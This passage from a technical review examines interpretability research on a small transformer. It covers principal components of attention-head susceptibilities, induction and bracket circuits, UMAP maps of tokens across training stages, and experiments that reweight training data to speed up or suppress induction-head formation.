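| Second "cat" in a repeated "black cat" | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Word ending | +1.2 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Word start | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Space | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

The two components are the last two columns, up to a constant factor. The average explains 96% of the variance, and the difference explains 4%. Both heads load positively on the average, but they load on the difference with opposite signs.

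Head A could be an induction head here, because its value for the repeated "cat" is lower than head B's. Only the component that accounts for 4% of the variance contains this difference, so a small share of the variance can include most of what distinguishes the heads.

The overall sign of a component is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of all its loadings and scores leaves the table unchanged. The meaningful information is which heads share a sign and which tokens raise or lower those heads' values.

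### The components at the end of training

Baker and colleagues (ICLR 2026) analysed the small model at step 49,900. They drew 20,000 tokens at random from each source and built one matrix for the eight heads of layer 0 and another for the eight heads of layer 1. They standardised each column so that heads with large values would not dominate.

To interpret a component, the paper took the tokens with the most extreme scores and calculated the percentage that belonged to each of six token types. These percentages need to be compared with how common each type is in the sample, which the paper also reports. The method describes the tokens at the two ends of a component, but not those in between.

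| Component | Share in layer 0 | Share in layer 1 | Tokens at the ends | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, induction tokens and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | All alike |
| Induction | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against induction tokens | Induction circuit against the rest |
| Bracket | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets at the negative end | Positive for 0:7, 1:3, 1:4 and 1:5, among others |

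### The uniform component

Every head has about the same loading on the uniform component, so this component orders the tokens but doesn't distinguish the heads. Its share of the variance implies that the average correlation between two heads is about 0.95 in layer 0 and about 0.99 in layer 1. Most of what is in one head's column is therefore also in the others.

Baker and colleagues interpret this component as word segmentation. A language model, like an infant, has to find where words begin and end in a continuous stream. That interpretation fits the contrast of word endings with word starts and spaces, but it doesn't explain why induction tokens and closing brackets group with word endings.

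Alternatively, these three types may depend on particular earlier tokens (the first pieces of the word, the earlier occurrence of the pair, or the opening bracket). The weak correlation between susceptibility and loss doesn't rule this out, since a token's loss doesn't measure how much context its prediction uses. Part of the component may also come from the estimator's shared term and not from the heads.

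*Towards Spectroscopy* reports that the first principal component explains 71% of the variance for Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. Setting nβ to zero, which makes the sampled weights just Gaussian noise around the checkpoint, raised the share to 87%. A large common component can therefore appear without sampling from the posterior, but using the posterior makes the model's components easier to tell apart.

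### The induction component

In layer 0, the induction component has positive loadings for the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 and the current-token head 0:5, and negative loadings for the other five heads. In layer 1, the loadings are positive for the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 and negative for the multigram heads 1:0 to 1:5. The positive heads are exactly those that Wang and colleagues had identified as the induction circuit by studying the heads' behaviour. The susceptibility analysis had no information about attention patterns or ablations.

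The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If one picked three heads at random from layer 0 and two from layer 1, the chance of getting these five would be 1 in 1,568. Baker and colleagues also repeated the analysis on the other three seeds, where the circuit has different members:

- seed 2: heads 0:1, 0:6 and 1:0;
- seed 3: heads 0:2, 0:4 and 1:6;
- seed 4: heads 0:0, 0:3, 0:6, 1:1 and 1:3.

The induction circuit again had the positive loadings in each seed. This replication is stronger evidence than the component's share of the variance, because each seed has its own trained weights and SGLD chains.

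The share is very small. In layer 1, the induction component changes a typical head's value by about 0.06 standard deviations, compared with almost 1 for the uniform component. In layer 0, it changes the value by about 0.14. Each head has its own chains, so sampling noise would produce differences between heads, but it would be unlikely to divide them along the boundary of a known circuit in four separate models.

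Baker and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit tends to express induction patterns while the other heads suppress them, and that these roles reverse for word endings. The relative part of this claim follows from the loadings and scores, since the component lowers the circuit heads' values on induction tokens and raises the other heads' values.

The claim about suppression doesn't follow from the negative loadings. Principal components are orthogonal, so if the first has roughly equal loadings on all heads, the loadings of the second must sum to about zero. Some heads therefore had to get negative loadings, even if every head helped with induction tokens to some degree. The finding is which heads have positive loadings and which have negative ones.

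The uniform component also raises every head's value on induction tokens. Because it is much larger than the induction component, an induction head can have a positive standardised value even on the tokens it predicts. This is consistent with the positive shift of head 1:6 on induction tokens in patents.

### The bracket component and the resampling check

Baker and colleagues say that the bracket component's match to a known function is less clear than the induction circuit's. Three of its positively loaded heads, 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, are Dyck heads, which Wang and colleagues had identified through ablation and which help predict the closing bracket that matches an earlier opening one. Head 1:4 is also positive, but it specialises in verb–particle phrases and in patterns such as the "://" and later "/" of a web address, which one could loosely regard as brackets.

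In layer 1 this component explains 0.11% of the variance, and the next five average 0.07%. When components explain such similar shares, PCA can mix them differently from one sample to the next.

Baker and colleagues addressed this problem by resampling. They drew 20,000 tokens per source ten times, repeated the analysis each time, and computed the mean and standard deviation of the top components' loadings and token-type percentages. They judged the variation small enough to support their interpretations.

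The check varied only the choice of tokens, drawing them from the same 160 contexts per source without repeating the SGLD sampling. The components therefore probably don't depend on which tokens were drawn, but the check can't detect errors in the sampled weights or peculiarities of those contexts. The other seeds partly test the sampling, at least for the induction component.

### A second analysis over all of training

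As an independent check, Baker and colleagues applied PCA to the whole-source susceptibilities. They used a matrix with one row for each source at each of the 29 checkpoints and one column for each of the sixteen heads. A source such as FreeLaw therefore traces a path through a sixteen-dimensional space during training, and PCA finds the few directions in which these paths vary most.

Three components explain 98% of the variance in this matrix:

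- The largest, with 85.78%, has similar loadings on all heads.
- The next, with 10.76%, is strongly positive for the previous-token head 0:1 and negative for the multigram heads 1:0 to 1:5.
- The smallest of the three, with 1.63%, is strongly positive for 0:0 and 0:5, negative for 0:2 and 0:7, and strongly negative for the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7.

This confirms that a uniform component dominates and that the multigram heads of layer 1 form a group separate from the induction heads, as the per-token analysis found.

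But it doesn't recover the induction circuit as a single group. The component that explains 10.76% of the variance singles out head 0:1, and the one that explains 1.63% puts the current-token head 0:5 on the opposite side from 1:6 and 1:7, although all three belong to the circuit. The evidence that PCA finds the whole circuit therefore comes from the per-token analysis and its replication across seeds.

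The check is also only partly independent, because it uses the same model, tether and sampler, and a source's susceptibility is an average of its tokens' susceptibilities. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that broad agreement is therefore unsurprising, but they consider the change of probes and the added checkpoints a non-trivial test. The shares in the two analyses aren't comparable, because one matrix covers single tokens at the end of training and the other covers source averages at many points in training.

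### Patterns in the data as modes

The theory behind structural inference is that groups of heads form in response to patterns in the data. The modes mentioned earlier define such patterns without hand-written token types. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, obtain them by writing the table of probabilities q(y | x) as a sum,

q(y | x) = Σ_α s_α · v_α(x) · u_α(y).

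Each term α is a mode, where v_α is a pattern over contexts, u_α is a pattern over next tokens, and the singular value s_α measures the strength of the connection between them. Multiplying each context's entries by the square root of that context's probability before the decomposition makes frequent contexts count for more.

The simplest mode consists of a single pair, which Chen and Murfet call an absolute bigram. The context x is always followed by y, and y never follows any other context. The mode's singular value is the square root of the probability of x, so if x has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the singular value is 0.01.

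In most modes, several contexts share several continuations. The full-stop example from *Towards Spectroscopy* illustrates this with three equally common contexts. The first is always followed by a capitalised word, the second always by a newline, and the third by either with equal probability.

| Next token | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 = 0.5 + 0.5 | 0 = 0.5 − 0.5 | 0.5 = 0.5 + 0 |
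| Newline | 0 = 0.5 − 0.5 | 1 = 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.5 = 0.5 + 0 |

In each cell, the first number after the equals sign comes from the average mode (singular value 0.71) and the second from the contrast mode (singular value 0.58). The contributions add up to one, but they aren't probabilities, because a single mode's contribution can be negative, as the table shows.

For real text, the full table is unknown and enormous. With a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens there are 125 billion possible contexts of length three, and the small model's contexts have up to 1,023 tokens. Chen and Murfet still computed some modes from the Pile, and these involve patterns such as punctuation, infinitives and newlines.

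### The factorisation of the response matrix

Baker and colleagues use the modes to explain why the response matrix should have a simple structure. They consider a change of the data that alters only the probabilities q(y | x) and leaves the distribution of contexts q(x) unchanged. One can write any such change as a sum over pairs of modes,

q'(y | x) − q(y | x) = Σ_αγ c_αγ · v_α(x) · u_γ(y),

where the coefficients c_αγ measure how far the change goes in the direction of each pair. The loss difference ΔL is then a sum with the same coefficients. Since the susceptibility is a covariance with ΔL, it is also such a sum,

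χ = Σ_αγ c_αγ · χ_αγ,

where χ_αγ is the head's response to one pair of modes. For all sources and all heads together, this becomes a product of matrices,

X = CP.

X is the response matrix. C (here a matrix, not a component) has one row per source and one column per pair of modes, and contains the coefficients c_αγ. P has one row per pair of modes and one column per head, and contains the responses χ_αγ. C doesn't depend on the model's weights, so all the information about the heads is in P.

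Researchers can estimate X but not C or P. PCA also writes X as a product of scores and loadings, and Baker and colleagues propose using it to infer the hidden factors. In this interpretation, a principal component's scores describe how its pattern appears in the data, and its loadings describe which heads respond to that pattern.

The two factorisations needn't agree, because CP equals (CR)(R⁻¹P) for any invertible matrix R, so the product doesn't determine its factors. PCA chooses factors with components at right angles, but the heads' true responses needn't be arranged that way. It also returns at most eight components for the eight heads of a layer, while the number of mode pairs is enormous. Baker and colleagues therefore claim only that PCA may recover linear combinations of modes, or a coarse version of them.

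The assumption that q(x) stays the same fits the paper's probes poorly. A tilt toward GitHub mostly changes which contexts occur. If a context is long enough that it appears only in code, its next-token probabilities are the same before and after the tilt, so q'(y | x) − q(y | x) is zero. A per-token probe changes the distribution of contexts even more, since it puts all its weight on a single context.

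The later per-token formula in *Towards Spectroscopy* is χ_xy = Σ_αβ s_αβ(xy) · χ_αβ − χ̄, where, in the notation used here, s_αβ(xy) = v_α(x) · u_β(y) and χ̄ = Σ_α s_α · χ_αα. It solves this problem because its derivation expands the token's own loss, so q(x) doesn't need to stay fixed. Averaging the formula over a source's tokens again gives X = CP, without that assumption. The coefficient for a pair of modes is now the source's average of s_αβ(xy), minus s_α when α and β are the same mode. The modes are still defined separately for each context length, which is a limitation because the response matrix mixes tokens from many positions.

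### Why similar tokens should lie close together

Together, a token's weights s_αβ(xy) form a profile, which the formula turns into a row of the response matrix. The difference between two rows is

χ_xy − χ_x'y' = Σ_αβ [ s_αβ(xy) − s_αβ(x'y') ] · χ_αβ.

If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, the differences in square brackets are small and the two rows are close together. This holds for any model whose responses χ_αβ are not too large.

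But two tokens with different profiles can still lie close together if they differ only in modes to which the heads barely respond. According to *Towards Spectroscopy*, a model separates tokens by the modes it has learned. With only sixteen heads, large differences in several modes can also cancel. Nearby rows may therefore share an explanation, but this needs checking against the text.

Chen and Murfet prove, under assumptions about the model's gradients, that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes whose singular values fall below a threshold, and that the inverse temperature in SGLD controls how weak a mode can be and still affect the estimate. If the same is true of susceptibilities, which rely on the same kind of samples, the strong modes will determine most of a row.

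The formula isn't evidence for the theory, because it is a change of basis and would hold for any other complete set of orthogonal patterns. The modes are a useful choice only if each token loads on a few of them. *Towards Spectroscopy* gives three conditions for this: the context fits few context patterns, the token fits few continuation patterns, and the weights with α = β dominate the others. Whether ordinary text meets them is an empirical question. The induction component is indirect support, because it links a group of heads to a recognisable kind of token.

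However, induction is probably not a single mode. A mode combines one pattern over contexts with one fixed pattern over next tokens, but in an induction pattern the right next token depends on the context. Suppose a language has 1,000 tokens and the next token is always whatever followed the current token earlier. The contexts followed by "cat" are then entirely different from those followed by "dog", so the decomposition has a separate mode for each of the 1,000 tokens. In real text, the induction component would then be the combined response to many modes, and the heads of the circuit would respond to each in much the same way.

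## Sign patterns across token types and the stages of training

At the end of training, the small model's response matrix has one dominant pattern that all the heads share and several much weaker ones that separate groups of heads. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues studied when these patterns appear. They calculated per-token susceptibilities at checkpoints throughout training, averaged them by token type, and mapped the tokens at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. The idea comes from developmental biology, where researchers map cells by gene activity and compare the maps as an embryo grows. Here tokens replace the cells, and each token's sixteen susceptibilities, one per head, replace the gene activities.

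### Averages by token type

Wang and colleagues calculated the per-pattern susceptibilities from about 2 million tokens and plotted them over training, with one curve for each head and each of the eight types.

The curves start close together and later spread apart. This is weak evidence that the heads have learned to treat the types differently, because the averages use raw values. If all of a head's susceptibilities grew by the same factor, its positive averages would rise and its negative ones would fall, so the curves would spread apart with no change in the pattern. Because of the tether, a steeper loss around the head is enough to cause this. But scaling by a positive factor can't change the sign of an average or the order of the types, so sign changes and crossings are more informative.

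### Maps of the tokens

For the maps, Wang and colleagues drew 20,000 tokens from each of thirteen sources. This gave a table with 260,000 rows and sixteen columns, one for each head of both layers. They standardised each column, which removes the differences in scale between heads and between checkpoints. They then applied UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), a method that turns points in many dimensions into a picture in two or three. It has roughly three steps:

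1. Find each point's nearest neighbours. These maps use 45 per point.
2. Link each point to its neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones. The scale for closeness is set separately around each point, so points in sparse regions get links about as strong as points in crowded regions.
3. Place the points in the picture and move them until linked points are close together and unlinked points are apart.

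The result reliably shows which points are near each other but is less reliable about everything else. Local scaling makes crowded and sparse regions look about equally dense. The distance between two unlinked groups means little, and whether a group looks attached to the rest can depend on a few links.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that UMAP distorts density and large-scale structure, citing a 2023 critique by Chari and Pachter of its use in genomics. As a check, they varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and the setting that controls how tightly points can pack from 0 to 0.5. They disregarded any feature that did not appear in every version.

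The final map is a long, thin body, called the "rainbow serpent" because each token type has its own colour. Points along each principal component were projected into the same map to relate its shape to the components. The uniform component runs along the length of the body, from tokens for which all heads have high susceptibilities to tokens for which all heads have low ones. The second component runs across the body, from "belly" to "back".

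### Up to step 900

At step 900, the end of stage LM1, the token types barely separate in the map. The uniform component accounts for 98.81% of the variance, compared with 95.19% at the end of training. The average correlation between two heads is therefore about 0.99 at step 900 and about 0.95 at the end.

The heads therefore already agree on an ordering of the tokens at step 900, but the ordering doesn't follow the token types. The loss is still falling quickly at this point, so its slope may contribute a lot to the susceptibilities, and that contribution may have little to do with whether a token starts or ends a word.

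The heads' similarity is unsurprising in LM1, when the model learns bigrams. A transformer can predict these with its embedding and unembedding tables alone, as Wang and colleagues note in their 2024 paper on single-head LLCs. Specialised heads would help little until the model starts to use more of the context.

### From step 900 to step 9,000

The averages change quickly between steps 900 and 9,000, which Wang and colleagues treat as stages LM2 and LM3. The average for word starts becomes negative and the average for word ends becomes positive, and the two types move to opposite ends of the body on the map. The average for spacing tokens begins to fall in both layers around step 1,000. The average for induction tokens is slightly negative until about step 2,000, then rises slowly, then quickly from some point before step 10,000.

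The paper is inconsistent about word starts. Its description of the final map places them towards the positive end, but its account of training has them moving to the negative end. The data support the negative end. In the table of principal components, word starts make up 30.2% of the most negative 1% of tokens on the uniform component, and Baker and colleagues also found that most heads respond negatively to word starts. The sentence that places word starts at the positive end and delimiters near the negative end may have the two reversed, since Baker and colleagues found positive values for closing brackets.

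The separation of word starts and word ends fits what the model learns in LM2. Hoogland and colleagues show that its predictions improve during this stage on common sequences of word pieces, such as "L", "in", "ux" and "S", "up", "reme". Predicting the last piece of such a word requires information from several earlier tokens, which only the heads can bring forward. A word start depends less on any particular earlier token. The heads' responses to word ends may therefore have changed because the model began to use more context to predict them, which would not imply that the heads suppress word ends.

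The map at step 9,000 is still mixed, apart from the two ends and a group of spacing tokens. Wang and colleagues call the main body "scrambled". There is no map at the boundary between LM2 and LM3, so the maps can't show which changes belong to which stage.

### From step 9,000 to the end

By step 17,500, the end of LM4, the token types form bands across the body, with induction tokens along one side and word ends along the other. The body is also thicker, which the paper measures without relying on UMAP. Among induction tokens, the second component's share of the variance rises from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500. Their separation from the other tokens along this component continues to the end of training.

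Wang and colleagues attribute the thickening to the induction circuit. This is plausible, since the induction heads form in LM4, but their analysis combines both layers, whereas Baker and colleagues analysed each layer separately. In the combined analysis, the second component is broadly positive on layer 0 and negative on layer 1, and within each layer its loadings are highest on the heads of the induction circuit. It therefore mixes the circuit with a general difference between the layers, and growth in that difference would also increase its share.

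Another circuit develops during LM4. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the multigram heads of layer 1 begin to read more from those of layer 0 during this stage, after reading less from them during LM2. In a test on synthetic sentences, they replaced what the layer 0 multigram heads send to the bracket-matching head 1:5 with its average, and the loss on nested brackets increased. The effect on brackets that were not nested was small by the end of training. The changes in the map during LM4 could therefore come from either circuit or both.

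The change in share also doesn't show that the second component grew in absolute terms. Its share could rise because induction tokens became more alike on the uniform component. Reporting the two variances separately would show whether the second component grew.

### Why induction tokens rise while the induction heads express them

The average susceptibility for induction tokens rises in both layers as the induction circuit forms, although Baker and colleagues say that the circuit expresses these tokens, which should mean negative susceptibilities. The two findings are compatible because the average includes the uniform component, while the claim about expression is based on the second component, which only compares heads with one another.

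Suppose, with invented numbers, that every head has an average of −0.1 on induction tokens at step 1,000. At the end of training, the eleven heads outside the circuit have an average of +1.0 and the five heads in the circuit have +0.6. Every head has risen, and the overall average has gone from −0.1 to about +0.9. But the heads in the circuit are now 0.4 below the rest, and the second component captures this gap.

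Baker and colleagues attribute the positive values to suppression by the heads outside the circuit. They note that susceptibilities increase with context length, which is consistent with this explanation because longer contexts contain more repeated pairs. But suppression by other heads doesn't explain why the induction heads would have positive values.

The estimator's shared term is positive for fragile tokens, which would explain the positive values in all the heads. Before the induction circuit forms, the model has no good way to predict an uncommon repeated pair, so noise doesn't make the prediction much worse. Once several heads work together to predict the repeat with confidence, noise in any of them can spoil the prediction.

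If this explanation is right, the rise would still indicate that the circuit is forming, but it would not show that any head opposes the repeats. One could check this by separating the shared term from each head's own covariance at a few checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 17,500. If the shared term is responsible, most of the rise should be absent from the heads' own covariances.

### Comparison with other measures of induction

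Researchers had already tracked the induction circuit in the same model with other measures, so Wang and colleagues could compare the timing.

| Measure | What it depends on | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | The weights of two heads | Gradual rise from about step 2,000, steeper from about 8,500 |
| Average susceptibility on induction tokens | Losses when the weights are noisy | Slow rise from about step 2,000, fast from some point before 10,000 |
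| Prefix-matching score | Attention on random sequences with a planted repeat | Mostly during LM4 |
| In-context-learning score | Loss on the 500th token minus loss on the 50th | Mostly during LM4 |

K-composition measures how much a later head (here an induction head) uses the output of an earlier one (a previous-token head) to decide where to attend. With W_OV for the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, and W_QK for the matrix that determines the later head's attention, the score is

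‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / ( ‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖ ),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when the later head reads from the same directions that the earlier head writes to.

The susceptibilities follow K-composition more closely than they follow the attention and behaviour scores, and begin to change thousands of steps before the induction heads show their characteristic attention pattern. One interpretation is that susceptibilities detect the circuit being prepared in the weights. This fits Hoogland and colleagues' finding that the circuit's heads begin to share part of the running vector during LM2.

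But the early rise could have a different cause. The induction rule requires the pair to be uncommon, but the token can still be easy to predict from a longer sequence. In a court opinion that repeats "Supreme", the piece "reme" probably counts as an induction token, because "up" is rarely followed by "reme". Yet a model that has learned the sequence "S", "up", "reme" can predict it without looking back at the earlier occurrence. The model learns many such sequences during LM2, so this could change the average on induction tokens from around step 2,000 even if no induction circuit formed.

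The prefix-matching score avoids this problem because it uses 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens each, in which only the planted repeat makes a token predictable. Measuring susceptibilities on the same sequences would give a cleaner comparison. If the early rise disappeared there, it would have come from the multigrams.

The timing is similar in the other three seeds. Wang and colleagues report that the per-pattern curves have much the same shape in all four, with especially regular curves for induction tokens in layer 1. Larger differences between seeds appear only after the curves have fanned out. The similarity makes it unlikely that the rise is an accident of one training run, but it doesn't establish which explanation is right, because the multigrams are also common to all four runs.

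### The spacing tokens

Apart from the induction tokens, the most visible change is in spaces, newlines, tabs and similar tokens. They make up about 42,000 of the 260,000 tokens in the sample. Early in training, they are spread evenly along the body. From about step 1,000, many move towards the negative end, and by step 9,000 one group has separated from the body completely.

The tokens in this group follow other spacing tokens. A typical example is a space after a run of spaces, as in indented code. By the end of training, the group forms a thin sheet projecting from the body, which Wang and colleagues call the "spacing fin". Tokens that follow longer runs of spacing tokens generally lie further out along the fin. Some tokens at the rim come after hundreds of spaces, and the longest run in the sample has 665.

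Wang and colleagues also calculated the average susceptibilities of spacing tokens that follow at least n others, for n from 1 to 80. These averages shift with the length of the run, so the ordering doesn't depend on UMAP. They conclude that the model develops a structure, possibly spread over many heads, that distinguishes spacing tokens and counts them, but they have no explanation of how it works. Later work tried to change this structure by reweighting the training data.

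The evidence that the model counts spaces is weaker than the evidence that tokens are ordered by run length. A run of spaces gets easier to predict as it gets longer. Once the model is almost certain of the next space, small changes to the weights hardly affect its loss on that token. The token's loss minus the ordinary loss then varies only because the ordinary loss varies, so the estimator gives nearly the same sixteen values for every such token. Tokens could therefore line up by run length because their values approach these sixteen as the model gets more certain, even if no part of the model counts spaces.

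This is an inference from the estimator's formula, but one could easily test it by comparing spaces that have the same loss and come after runs of different lengths. If run length still predicts their susceptibilities, the model distinguishes lengths and not just degrees of certainty.

By step 17,500, the fin has reattached to the body at the negative end, where the single spaces between words are, as expected if short runs of spaces resemble single spaces. By the end of training, it has also attached at the positive end, near the newlines, which Wang and colleagues find harder to explain.

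These details deserve less weight than the ordering. UMAP does not reliably show whether groups are connected, and the paper's specific check on the detachment covers only 45 to 125 neighbours. All four seeds have a spacing fin, but a group of spacing tokens detaches only in seeds 1 and 2, so the detachment is not a necessary step in forming the fin.

The fin also shows why Wang and colleagues used UMAP and not just PCA. In a plot of the first three principal components, which explain 98.4% of the variance, the fin disappears and its tokens form a dense cluster, so the differences that separate them are in the remaining 1.6%. Numeric tokens likewise separate only on the fifth component, which explains 0.28% of the variance. The uniform and second components therefore leave out some of the structure, but patterns this small are also more vulnerable to errors in the sampling.

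### Do the sign patterns detect the stages?

Wang and colleagues chose the checkpoints for the maps from the LLC boundaries, so the maps can't show that susceptibilities detect the stages of training. The token types would look different at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 even if they had changed at a constant rate throughout training. The sign patterns are still useful because they show which tokens are involved in the changes between boundaries, whereas the LLC does not.

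The curves of averages could provide a better test because they cover more checkpoints. Baker and colleagues published the list of 29 checkpoints that they used for the whole-source susceptibilities. Wang and colleagues don't print a list of their own, but all four of their map checkpoints are on it, so they probably used it too. This is how it covers the stages:

| Stage | Steps | Checkpoints | Gap between checkpoints |
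|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | 10 | 100 |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | 7 | 100 to 1,000 |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | 2 | 1,000 |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | 4 | 1,000 to 2,500 |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | 6 | 2,500 to 10,000 |

Three of the four boundaries, at steps 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, fall between checkpoints. The next checkpoints after 8,500 and 17,000 are 9,000 and 17,500, which probably explains why *Embryology of a Language Model* ends LM3 and LM4 slightly later than the original analysis does.

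A change can be dated only to the interval between two checkpoints. If the fast rise on induction tokens begins between the checkpoints at steps 8,000 and 9,000, the curves can't show whether it begins before or after the boundary at 8,500. The change on spacing tokens around step 1,000 is easier to date because there are checkpoints at 900, 1,000 and 1,500. Stage LM3 has only two checkpoints, too few to show a curve levelling off at both the start and the end of the stage.

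The list is also so coarse that a change can easily match a boundary by chance. Of the 27 checkpoints between the first and the last, nine are on a boundary or next to one: 800, 900, 1,000, 6,000, 7,000, 8,000, 9,000, 15,000 and 17,500. A change placed at random on one of the 27 would appear to match a boundary a third of the time.

A blind test would need checkpoints chosen without reference to the LLC curve. If each were 5% later than the one before, there would be about 127 between steps 100 and 50,000, with five or six in LM3. Baker and colleagues needed 200 GPU-hours per checkpoint for a single-token analysis, and at that rate the test would take about 25,000 GPU-hours per seed. Using fewer tokens would reduce the compute. Adding checkpoints only around the known boundaries would reduce it further, but the test would no longer be blind.

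The rule for finding changes would also have to be fixed in advance. Hoogland and colleagues' procedure for finding the stage boundaries needs no human judgement once its settings are chosen. One could choose the settings for the susceptibility curves on one seed and apply them to the others, without looking at their LLC curves. Hoogland and colleagues also use the same random noise and batches at every checkpoint, which makes their curves smoother. Doing the same here would help distinguish real changes between neighbouring checkpoints from sampling noise.

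Even this test would not be fully independent of the LLC, because the shared term is also multiplied by the observable's average, which is proportional to the head's LLC estimate. A bend in a head's LLC curve can therefore produce a bend in its raw susceptibilities for many token types at once. It would be better to look for changes in quantities that don't depend on a head's scale, such as the order of the token types or the second component's share of the variance.

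The training runs would also need different stage boundaries. The boundaries differ only slightly across the four seeds, and Wang and colleagues used the same checkpoints for all of them. If susceptibilities track the stages, their changes should shift with the boundaries, for example in a model trained on different data. Hoogland and colleagues' one-layer model would be a useful control, because an induction circuit needs two layers. If the average on induction tokens also rises from about step 2,000 in that model, the early rise doesn't come from the induction circuit.

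## Testing the reading by reweighting the training data

The evidence so far comes from checkpoints of models trained on ordinary text. Some heads in these checkpoints may respond distinctively to repeated pairs, and this response may have grown while the induction circuit formed. That doesn't show that the repeated pairs caused the circuit to form. Other text could have caused it, or the response could be a side effect of something else the model learned at the same time. Testing this requires changing the training data, training a new model and checking whether the circuit changes too.

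Wang and Murfet ran tests of this type in *Patterning*. They also used the susceptibilities to work backwards from the response they wanted in the heads to the change in the data that should produce it.

### Solving for the data

Let μ be the list of posterior averages of the observables, one per head, and let dh be a list of small changes in the weight of each token in the training data. The two are related by

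dμ = χ dh,

where χ is the response matrix with one row per head and one column per token, so the earlier tables are on their side here. Wang and Murfet leave out a factor of nβ. To pattern a model, one picks a target change in μ and solves for dh. With sixteen heads and many thousands of tokens, there are far more unknowns than equations, so many reweightings produce the same change. The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse χ† selects the one with the smallest sum of squares:

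dh_opt = χ† dμ_target.

If no reweighting produces the target exactly, the formula gives one that comes as close as possible.

A singular value decomposition shows what the pseudoinverse does. It writes χ as a sum of terms σ_α u_α v_αᵀ, each of which couples a pattern over heads, u_α, to a pattern over tokens, v_α, with strength σ_α. (These patterns come from the model's responses, unlike the modes of the table q(y | x).) The solution is then

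dh_opt = Σ_α (1/σ_α) · ⟨u_α, dμ_target⟩ · v_α.

If the target is a single pattern over heads, u_β, only one term is nonzero, and the best reweighting is v_β/σ_β. So to strengthen or weaken one structure, one reweights the tokens along the matching pattern, v_β.

A unit of reweighting along v_β moves the heads by σ_β units, so moving them by one unit takes 1/σ_β units of reweighting, which is more when the coupling is weaker. In the small model, the uniform component explains 95.75% of the variance, the second component 2.24%, and the fifth 0.24%. If one treats the principal components as the patterns above, their strengths are proportional to the square roots of these percentages. The same change in μ then takes about 6.5 times as much reweighting along the second component as along the uniform one, and about 20 times as much along the fifth.

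Estimation errors grow in the same way. If a true strength of 0.1 is estimated as 0.05, the multiplier 1/σ doubles from 10 to 20. Elliott and Murfet recommend replacing 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ), where λ is a small positive ridge penalty. With λ = 0.01, the multiplier is 5 for the true strength and 4 for the mistaken estimate, while the multiplier for a strength of 10 barely changes. However, the reweighting is then no longer aimed exactly at the target.

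### Reweighting the induction tokens

The second principal component separates the induction circuit from the other heads, and induction tokens have the most negative scores on it. Wang and Murfet targeted this component. If the reading is right, giving more weight to tokens with strongly negative scores during training should make the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight should delay or prevent it.

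They measured susceptibilities for about 4,000 steps' worth of training text and gave every token a score on the component. In an abstract about an enzyme, for example, the most negative scores fall on rare biological terms, and only from their second appearance onwards. The score then set the weight on the token's loss during training. Tokens with scores above 0 kept a weight of 1, tokens with scores below −2 got a weight a, and the weight changed linearly in between.

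| Condition | Weight below −2 | Weight at −1 | Weight above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repress-0x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Baseline-1x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Induce-2x | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Induce-4x | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

The formula would also change the weight of tokens with positive scores, in the opposite direction, so this reweighting matches it only in part. Weights of 0 and 4 are also far from the infinitesimal shift used to define a susceptibility. Elliott and Murfet say that the pseudoinverse gives the direction of the change and that its size is chosen separately.

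Wang and Murfet trained four new models per condition for up to about 20,000 steps, long enough to see the circuit form, which normally happens between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Each model went through the same text about five times, and Baseline-1x controls for that repetition. The sampler used a step size of 0.0003 instead of 0.001, with 300 draws per chain. In the one-weight model with a = 2, the smaller step size cuts the error in the susceptibility from 21% to about 6%.

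To check whether the circuit formed, they used the prefix-matching score for induction heads and a similar attention score for previous-token heads. They also computed each head's average susceptibility on induction tokens, using the original data distribution.

With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and the average susceptibilities on induction tokens were about a tenth of the baseline values. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. The previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. Baseline models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while the Induce-4x models often had three. Wang and Murfet plot the speed-up but don't give it as a number of steps.

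The attention scores cover all sixteen models, but several other measurements come from one seed per condition, including the second component's share of the variance. That share was 0.98% in Repress-0x, 2.96% in the baseline, 2.88% in Induce-2x and 2.16% in Induce-4x. The drop in Repress-0x is consistent with a missing circuit, but the share did not rise when the circuit was stronger, so it is a poor measure of the circuit's strength.

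The baseline had the lowest loss on the original data, and Repress-0x had the highest. The stronger induction circuits in the Induce models therefore did not make them better overall. The losses of Repress-0x and Induce-2x diverged from the baseline's at about the time the circuit normally forms, and the loss of Induce-4x diverged earlier.

In Repress-0x, the average susceptibilities for word parts, word ends, numbers and opening brackets also changed, so the reweighting was not perfectly targeted. Losing the circuit could have caused this, or it could be because some of the down-weighted tokens belong to these types.

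### Would a simpler reweighting do as well?

The experiment supports the claim that susceptibilities point to data that matter for the induction circuit. Its evidence is more direct than any measurement at a checkpoint, since only the weights on the tokens differ between conditions. It is less clear how much the susceptibilities contributed, because anyone who knew what an induction head does could have guessed the result. The circuit helps to predict repeated pairs, so a model that gets no training signal from those tokens is under little pressure to form it.

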